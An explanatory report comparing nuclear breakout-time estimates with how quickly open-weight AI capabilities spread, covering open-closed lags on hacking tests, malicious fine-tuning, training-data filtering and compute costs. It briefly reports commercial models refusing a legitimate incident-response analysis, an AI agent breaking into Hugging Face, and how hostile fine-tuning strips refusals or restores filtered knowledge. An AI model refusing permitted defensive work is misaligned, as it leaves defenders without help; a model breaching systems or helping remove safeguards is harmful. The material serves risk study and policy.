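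The time needed to produce material for a single bomb is also an odd measure. FPRI argues that Iran would have to test a weapon before anyone believed it had a working one, and a country with only one bomb's worth of material would have none left after the test. A cautious government would want enough for at least two or three bombs, in case the first test failed.

The standard calculation also assumes that a state will use its declared plants, but the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) point out in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that no country has ever diverted material from inspected plants and raced for a bomb, probably because it would risk being caught and attacked before it finished. Secret programmes, by contrast, have often surprised outsiders. Heinonen's examples include the Soviet centrifuge programme, a Syrian reactor and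 North Korea's centrifuge plant.

The formula also assumes that everything works. Henderson thinks this unlikely even without the foreign sabotage that has repeatedly disrupted Iran's enrichment programme.

The time to a first weapon starts only when a government decides to build one. For more than a year before the 2025 strikes, Iran had been able to produce enough material for a bomb very quickly, according to the Arms Control Association. US intelligence agencies still judged that its leader had not ordered a weapon.

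Defenders of breakout time can accept most of these objections. They reply that it measures the step that inspectors can observe. Inspectors can count the machines and containers of uranium at a declared enrichment plant, while much of the other work can go on in a small laboratory. Negotiators can write a limit on centrifuges into an agreement, but not a limit on what scientists know. In an email to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals and added that it had also helped to sell the agreement politically.

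This is a good defence where inspectors have access. In Iran, they have had no access to the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025, so estimates of breakout time there now depend on guesses about things inspectors were supposed to count.

### Timing the whole project

Other researchers have tried to time everything from the decision to the finished weapon. An influential early attempt was *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by a team under the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Sagan describes how they sorted countries without nuclear weapons by what each already had:

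- Nine countries with advanced nuclear industries and full access to fissile material, including Japan, West Germany and South Africa, would need one year.
- Fifteen countries with a reactor, but no fissile material outside its fuel, would need four years. This was the time Wohlstetter's team allowed for building a reprocessing plant.
- Every other country would need at least six years, to build both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

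Wohlstetter's team called these times rough approximations based on American experience. Sagan thinks the six-year figure is especially low because it seems to assume that nobody would obstruct the effort. He also objects that the four-year estimate has the country finishing its weapon by the time the reprocessing plant is complete, although it would have no plutonium until the plant was running. The list was a poor forecast of who would build a bomb, since only South Africa went on to build one among the nine countries supposedly a year away.

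Robert Harney and colleagues used a much more detailed method in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (2006). They broke a uranium programme into 196 tasks and worked out how soon a state that already had processed ore could complete them all. Six weapons would take 338 weeks (six and a half years) at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash programme. Even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks to make its first weapon.

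The crash programme saves less than a quarter of the time. In a project like this, many tasks can't begin until others have finished, and the longest chain of such tasks determines how long the project takes. Hiring more people for a task outside that chain doesn't shorten the project.

Harney's team also relied on American experience, and Sagan thinks this could make their estimates too short or too long. A new nuclear state might be slower than the United States because it is less competent. But it might be faster if it skips much of the testing and safety work that American designers consider normal, buys a design on the black market, or completes many of the tasks in secret before it has any material.

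A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, examined actual programmes in many countries, including some that failed or were abandoned. The table gives some of its results, as Sagan reproduces them.

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to a pilot plant | Average time to significant production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
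| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Laser enrichment | 14 | 0 | None given | None given |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |

These averages are much longer than the engineers' schedules. Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for a reprocessing plant, whereas countries took ten on average to reach significant production. Harney's team estimated that a whole uranium programme would take five to six and a half years, less than half the average for centrifuge enrichment alone. Part of the difference may be that some of the countries in the historical record were in no hurry.

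The averages can also make success look more certain than it was. Only seven of the eighteen countries interested in centrifuges succeeded, and the average excludes the other eleven because they have no finishing time. The three-year figure for electromagnetic enrichment is based on only one successful country.

Sagan doubts that past averages apply to new programmes. Export controls have tightened, which should slow latecomers, but illicit suppliers may speed some of them up. The fastest time on record is also not a sensible worst case for every country, because it may belong to an advanced industrial state.

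### Simulating the steps

All these estimates give a single number for each case, although the length of almost every step is uncertain. In his Texas A&M doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, David Sweeney developed a computer tool that accounts for this uncertainty. It uses a stochastic Petri net, a diagram of steps in which each step takes a random amount of time and can start only when everything it needs is ready. The tool picks a duration for every step from a plausible range, follows the diagram to the end and records the total time. Repeating this many times produces a distribution, from which an analyst can read, for example, the chance that a state would finish within three years.

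An invented example shows why this is better than adding up averages. Suppose a state has to produce material and build the weapon's other parts, and can do both at once. Each job takes either one or three years, with equal probability. Final assembly then takes one more year.

- Each of the first two jobs takes two years on average, so adding the year of assembly suggests a total of three years.
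- But assembly has to wait for the slower job. Both jobs take one year only a quarter of the time, which gives a total of two years.
- In the other three-quarters of cases at least one job takes three years, and the total is four.

The true average is therefore three and a half years, and the "expected" total of three years never occurs. Real programmes have far more steps that cannot start until others finish, so using average durations tends to underestimate the total.

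Sweeney's tool assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, that the analyst knows the possible routes, and that the analyst can estimate how long each step takes. For a secret programme, most of the difficulty lies in the last two assumptions, though Sweeney calls all three simple. The tool's advantage is that other people can see and change its assumptions, unlike those of an intelligence estimate based on classified information.

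Sweeney checked the tool against the American wartime programme and then against those of Pakistan and South Africa. The Pakistani case suggested that A. Q. Khan may have saved his country little time. Nurym (2021), in *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case*, later applied the tool to India's first nuclear explosion and calculated the breakout time separately from the time to a weapon. These checks are useful but fairly undemanding, because someone reconstructing a finished programme already knows which route the country took and roughly how long it needed, while a forecaster knows neither. Sweeney acknowledges that no experiment can validate a simulation of future events.

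The tool is probably more reliable for comparisons, such as Sweeney's finding that a commercial enrichment plant would bring South Korea closer to a weapon. He found that a conventional reprocessing plant, or one using a newer method called pyroprocessing, would also shorten the time, though the enrichment plant stood out. If he misjudged how long a later step would take, the error would affect the times both with and without the new plant, so much of it should cancel out in the comparison.

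### Sagan's objection to a single measure

Sagan concludes from the earlier studies that any general measure of how quickly states could build a bomb is likely to be "a chimera". He writes that there is no standard period for developing nuclear weapons, unlike pregnancy, which takes about nine months for nearly everyone. Two states could start with the same technology and take very different lengths of time to build one.

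Much of the difference comes from how governments work, which can't be measured by counting reactors or engineers. Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's president, ran an unsuccessful nuclear programme and chose scientists largely for their willingness to support her bid for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. President Nasser underfunded Egypt's programme partly because an ally of his main rival ran it.

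Such stories are hard to turn into a correction, though. Jacques Hymans argues that highly personal dictatorships take longer to build a weapon and fail more often. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was corrupt and its officials were afraid to report bad news, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found it much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought. North Korea, which also fits Hymans's description, built a bomb.

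One response is to include political decisions in the model. *Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons* combines uncertain times for each stage with estimates of how different leaders would direct the programme, using Pakistan as its example. This makes the political assumptions explicit, but analysts still have to guess what each leader would do.

Sagan's argument is a decisive objection to a league table that gives every country a number of months, but a much weaker one to an estimate for a single country that specifies the weapon, the starting stock, the pace of work and whether the country has outside help. Even a rough estimate can be useful when the differences between countries are large. A country would plan differently for a neighbour with 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent than for one with only natural uranium, even if nobody could say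 when either would finish a bomb.

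## What open model weights put within reach

Published weights store the work of training, much as enriched uranium stores the work of enrichment. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 180 years to do that many.

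Unlike uranium, weights can spread without anyone giving them up. Every copy is exact, and running a model does not use it up.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. A stock of uranium, by contrast, can be weighed by inspectors, shipped abroad by agreement or bombed by an enemy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model, and an improved version helps only the people who choose to install it.

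The comparison also fails on measurement. Engineers can calculate how much separative work it would take to enrich Iran's 60 percent uranium to weapons grade, but no similar unit exists for the work needed to bring a downloaded model to a dangerous capability. Training compute is a poor substitute. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used more than six times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, yet it scores about 128 on the group's general index of ability, while Kimi K2.5 scores about 148. Between the two models, developers had learned to get more from each operation.

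Researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, how much fine-tuning can improve them, and how much effort it takes to add knowledge that a developer left out.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The release lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

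The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each task. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest tasks, and the hardest usually require ten or more years of experience. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and did about as well as the best closed models of February at all four difficulty levels. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model released five months before it.

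The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

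The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. This matters less for the lag between open and closed models, since both faced the same easy conditions. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate their capability slightly.

A bigger limitation is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the best models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model matched February's best in June, but that does not mean another would match April's best in August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out,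 but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

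That rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag grew to six months. The definition of "about equal" can therefore account for half of the difference between a short lag and a long one. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The most recent estimates of the lag between closed and open models are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index and measured the time since a closed model first matched or beat each open model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

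Kimi had not become worse in those 29 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. If an open model comes out 64 days behind and no better one follows for 120 days, the gap grows to 184 days and averages 124 days, or about four months, over that period. The average gap over time will therefore usually be longer than the gap on release day, even if both researchers use the same index.

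Release-day lags also vary a lot among open-weight models. Raschka's figures for major models since 2024 include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, came out 175 days behind. A company that will only use American models therefore has to wait about three months longer than one that will use Chinese ones, but a criminal group is unlikely to limit itself in this way.

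### Why the gap depends on the task

Public tests tend to understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder at raising their scores on public tests. If so, an index built mostly from public tests understates the lag. The index also leaves out closed models that their developers have not released, which makes the lag look shorter still.

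A lag in months depends on the speed of the leaders as well as on the difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the conversion explicit, using data on how long a task models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months:

lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

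If the closed models had been doubling every eleven months, the same difference in ability would have meant a lag of nearly nine months.

Some skills also spread more slowly than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

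| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that a model can complete | 4.4 months |
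| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, on a single day | 93 days |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in the summer of 2026, has uneven capabilities. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but in a US government evaluation it failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. TechInformed notes that the closed American models were tested with some safeguards switched off, so the public could not have got the same results from them.

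The Decoder offers a possible explanation, based on an American official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks requests for it. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on general tests without learning the more dangerous skill. If that is right, a closed developer's safeguards may protect its own model and also slow the spread of a capability to open models, but only while their developers rely on the closed model's outputs.

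A model's average result can be misleading, because an attacker who can make repeated attempts may need only one success. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but Forkast reports that it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten.

The gap also doesn't show whether an open model is already good enough for a given use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six months, but that doesn't matter to an actor who wants only this capability.

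### Who has to wait

Actors do not all depend on open weights to the same degree. A state might steal a closed model or train its own, while a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software probably has to wait for a download. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates what publication adds for each kind of actor. In the model, each actor finds an adequate substitute at some rate per year, λ, counting every route from theft to a rival's release. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the published model would be worth q to that actor, then publication adds on average:

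expected gain = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. After one year, about 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication would therefore help the defenders more. An opportunist with no other route would gain almost the full value of q. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey does not conclude that publication is the better policy, since harm from opportunists could outweigh the benefit to defenders.

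What counts as "adequate" also depends on the task. Commey points out that a model can be a good substitute when the task is finding software flaws but not when it is carrying out a complete break-in. Actors may also need time after downloading a model before they can use it effectively, so the publication date is only the earliest that the capability could be in use.

### How far fine-tuning can push a model

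All the lags above come from models more or less as their developers released them, and fine-tuning could make those models more capable. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer acts as an attacker would and makes the model as capable as possible at something dangerous.

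The researchers trained gpt-oss separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

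Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" risk in both fields under its own safety policy. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

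The comparison with open models matters because an attacker gains little from a new download if an equally capable model is already available. General test scores fit OpenAI's conclusion. On Epoch AI's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141 and o3 about 147. An open-weight model from Alibaba, released eleven days before gpt-oss, scores about 146. The margins of error overlap, and the models were scored without any malicious fine-tuning, but the results give no reason to think that gpt-oss was more capable than other open models.

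A test like this sets a lower limit on what a model can do. Someone else with similar resources could match the score OpenAI's team reached, and others might exceed it. Crossing the "High" level would therefore have confirmed the danger. The fine-tuned model fell short of that level, which makes the danger less likely but doesn't rule it out.

OpenAI's failure makes an attacker's success less likely, but how much less depends on the attacker. Few criminal groups have OpenAI's staff, computing power or familiarity with the model, so its failure is fairly good evidence about what such groups could have done in 2025. The evidence is weaker for a state, and it weakens with time because the published weights remain available while training methods and the software around them improve. OpenAI was also testing a product it hoped to release, so an equally determined attempt by outsiders would be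 more convincing.

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. It follows that an ordinary test of the released version is not enough, and that a developer should judge a large model by what such an actor could get it to do.

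They also argue that developers of open models should act on lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones. A closed developer that finds a worrying capability can still reduce some of the risk by watching for abuse and restricting access. Without those controls, an open developer has to leave a wider margin of safety before release. In their framework, the size of that margin depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

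But risk may not stay concentrated among strong actors. Tse and colleagues note that one group can fine-tune a model for harm and then share the altered weights. Less skilled users could then quickly get the same results without the expertise to make the changes themselves, though they would still need machines to run the model.

### Restoring what a developer left out

Most safeguards on an open-weight model teach it to refuse harmful requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, as Anthropic notes about its own models, and further training can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the University of Oxford, AISI and the research group EleutherAI, reports that earlier safeguards of this kind had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps (adjustments of the weights) of hostile fine-tuning.

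A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, and the effort this takes is a measure of how well the safeguard works. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text on biology that could help with weapons as well as with legitimate work. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They still did badly on those questions after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments).

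This is hundreds of times more steps than the earlier safeguards survived, but it is a small amount of computing. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack used about:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training the smaller gpt-oss model took 5.5 × 10²³ operations, more than 40,000 times as many as the study's largest retraining attempt. The filter would probably stop a casual user, but the experiment did not test what a state or a large company could restore with a much bigger budget. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The results support this only for attempts up to the size tested.

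People can also get around filtering without training the model. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it with the question. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the removed documents are hard to find.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is harder to interpret because the company had filtered the model's training data, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to its description quoted in Fortune (2025). In the biology test, the researchers attacking the model gave it a web browser to look for the missing information. Its result below o3 could reflect the filter, the model's more limited general ability, or both. The distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, but a developer deciding whether to filter its next model would want to know how much the filter contributed.

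Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's training data was filtered. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies reveal little about their training data, and that few academic groups can afford this kind of research. Anthropic has published a partial result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and training new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 percent relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities.

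Suppose that guessing would get 25 percent of the questions right and the unfiltered model gets 40 percent. Losing a third of that 15-point advantage over guessing would leave the filtered model at 35 percent. It would keep two-thirds of the harmful knowledge that the test detects, even before anyone tried to restore the rest.

Filtering looks less durable in models trained on biological sequences than in models trained on text. These biological models learn from DNA or proteins and can predict or design new ones. Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) describe filtering as the usual protection for those that work with genetic sequences. Developers typically leave out data on dangerous pathogens. But in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson warn that filtering offers limited protection in open-weight models such as Evo 2, which anyone can modify.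 The study they describe found that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it, according to Scale AI, which took part in the study.

The difference from *Deep Ignorance* may arise because a fact about a weapon is hard to work out from unrelated text, whereas harmless organisms and pathogens share much of their biology. A model trained on harmless organisms has therefore probably learned something about pathogens. If so, a good result from filtering a language model's training data gives little reassurance about doing the same for a biological model.

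In the largest commercial example so far, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears about attacks by increasingly autonomous AI.

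Without the cut, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. Moonshot's cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the improvement. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker who can easily retry would complete some of those tasks without altering the model. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking had also been much of the reason to think open models were further behind in this field than in others. By this test, most of that weakness disappeared within about three months.

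The cut also came late in the model's training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the training that followed. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, were never trained on the filtered material. Whatever Kimi K3's base had learned about hacking is presumably still in the new weights, so restoring the lost points may take less training than teaching a model from scratch. Moonshot's earlier score of 90.5 percent also shows an attacker that the missing skill is attainable.

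## The computing power still needed

Downloaded weights are useless without computing power. How much an actor needs depends on whether it wants to run the model, fine-tune it, or train an equally good one from scratch. These needs differ by factors of thousands, so saying that a group "has enough compute" means little without naming the task.

### Running, fine-tuning and training

A machine running a model has to hold the weights in fast memory and do arithmetic for every token it reads or writes. Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does. Most of its 2.8 trillion parameters are in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so processing a token uses about 103 billion parameters. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones. The chip-maker AMD (2026) puts the size of the weights at 1.56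 terabytes.

In its launch post (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more connected accelerators, specialised chips that do AI's arithmetic. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes. Commey concludes that actors without a 64-chip system are still far from being able to use K3, even if they can download it.

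Someone who needs only one copy of K3 can run it on less hardware than Moonshot recommends, because the recommendation is about efficiency, which matters most to a company serving many users. On the day the weights came out, AMD showed K3 running on one server with eight of its chips and tested it on 1,319 mathematics questions. The weights and a million-token conversation would fill about 71 percent of the server's memory, though AMD's test used much shorter texts. AMD made no claims about speed. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, runs one copy of K3 on 16 of them.

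A smaller model may also be good enough. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, larger open-weight models generally scored higher, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K2.6, which has about twice as many parameters. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models.

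Having suitable machines ready can matter a great deal in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commey recounts that the company's response team wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself. A small hospital could have downloaded the same model but might have lacked the machines to run it.

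Fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running the model, because the software has to store the corrections it is making as well as the weights. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3, which is the memory of roughly 145 of AMD's chips. Other methods leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, which takes far less memory. On the day K3 was released, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced that software for running the model and training it further was available.

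Once the model fits, a modest fine-tuning job does not take much arithmetic. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter for each token, counting only the active parameters, fine-tuning K3 on 300 million tokens would take:

6 × 103 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a standard unit, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the job would take about 130 chip-hours.

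Training a capable model from scratch takes much more computing power. The developers of A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model for the South Korean government's sovereign AI project, planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at the same 40 percent of full speed the run would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The plan excludes the further training that follows the main run.

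The table puts the three needs on one scale. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token.

| Job | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run Kimi K3 for 100 million tokens | Up to 2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 at a minimum, 64 or more recommended |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | About 145, or far fewer if most weights stay fixed |
| Train A.X K2 from scratch | 3 × 10²⁴ | 512 for 70 days |

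At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per H100, the fine-tuning job would cost about $400 and the training run about $6.5 million. Matching the best closed models would cost far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that presumably includes running its models for customers.

### What one long hacking run costs

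The UK AI Security Institute has estimated the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack, in which the model processes 100 million tokens. According to Commey, an attempt cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

These costs are low partly because an agent rereads the same material many times, and developers charge much less for text the system has already processed. Moonshot's prices for K3 show the effect. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for repeated input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. If 90 million of the 100 million tokens were repeats, 9 million were new and 1 million were output, the run would cost:

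$27 + $27 + $15 = $69

Without the discount for repeats, it would cost $312.

The institute based its cost estimates on the developers' advertised prices, but it did not run the open-weight models through the developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed. The estimates also cover only the use of the model. An attacker would still need someone to direct the work and a way to reach the target, and a day of a skilled person's time would probably cost more than any of these runs. A defender who used the same models to find weaknesses would have to pay to fix those weaknesses.

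The figures are also per attempt. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If Claude succeeded every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro would be cheaper per success as long as it succeeded more than about once in 71 attempts. This comparison assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the money spent on it, which is true on a practice network, but on a real network a failure might alert the defenders.

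### Why the leaders stay ahead as costs fall

An actor who cannot afford a job today may be able to afford it later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what falling training costs do for actors with different budgets. In their model, performance p depends on i, the money an actor spends on computing power for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

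Here f_h gives the number of arithmetic operations that a given number of dollars buys, which rises as chips deliver more operations per dollar. The function f_a gives the performance that a given number of operations produces, which rises as researchers find better training methods.

When either function improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the largest investors too.

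Suppose a leading company, an ordinary firm and a hobbyist all want to train a model with some new capability, and none of them can yet afford it. As efficiency improves, the company can afford it first, then the firm and finally the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist has the capability, the company can do other things that none of them could do at the start.

If all three budgets stayed the same, the company would keep its lead. In practice, leading companies tend to move further ahead because they spend more each year and keep some of their best methods secret. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If efficiency tripled in a year, a hobbyist with a fixed budget could do the equivalent of three times as much training, while a company that also quadrupled its spending could do twelve times as much.

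This lead can protect other people if the leaders use it for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But it helps less once a weaker model is good enough for the harmful task. Pilz and colleagues point to handwritten digits, which computers could recognise with more than 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving later models little room to do better. They also warn that some fields may favour attackers. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

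In the basic model, actors can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing weights removes this barrier. Once a suitable open-weight model exists, an actor has to wait only until it can afford to run that model, rather than until it can afford to train one.

### How long a small budget has to wait

The wait is easy to calculate if costs fall at a steady rate. Suppose a job costs C today, the actor has a budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the job costs C ÷ gᵗ. The actor can afford it once that equals B, so gᵗ = C ÷ B, and taking logarithms gives:

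t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, estimates g for the use of AI models. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If an actor has a thousandth of the money it needs, the wait is:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(13) = 6.91 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 2.7 years

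The wait grows much more slowly than the gap between cost and budget. An actor with a millionth of the money would wait twice as long.

The wait is more sensitive to how fast costs fall, which varies widely from test to test. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an Epoch AI example in which the cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell about 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year on two mathematics tests. At the slower rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take almost six years.

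All these rates are for using a model, not training one. Training seems to be getting cheaper more slowly, though the evidence is much thinner:

- Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is about 3.8-fold a year.
- Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price, or about 3.2-fold a year.
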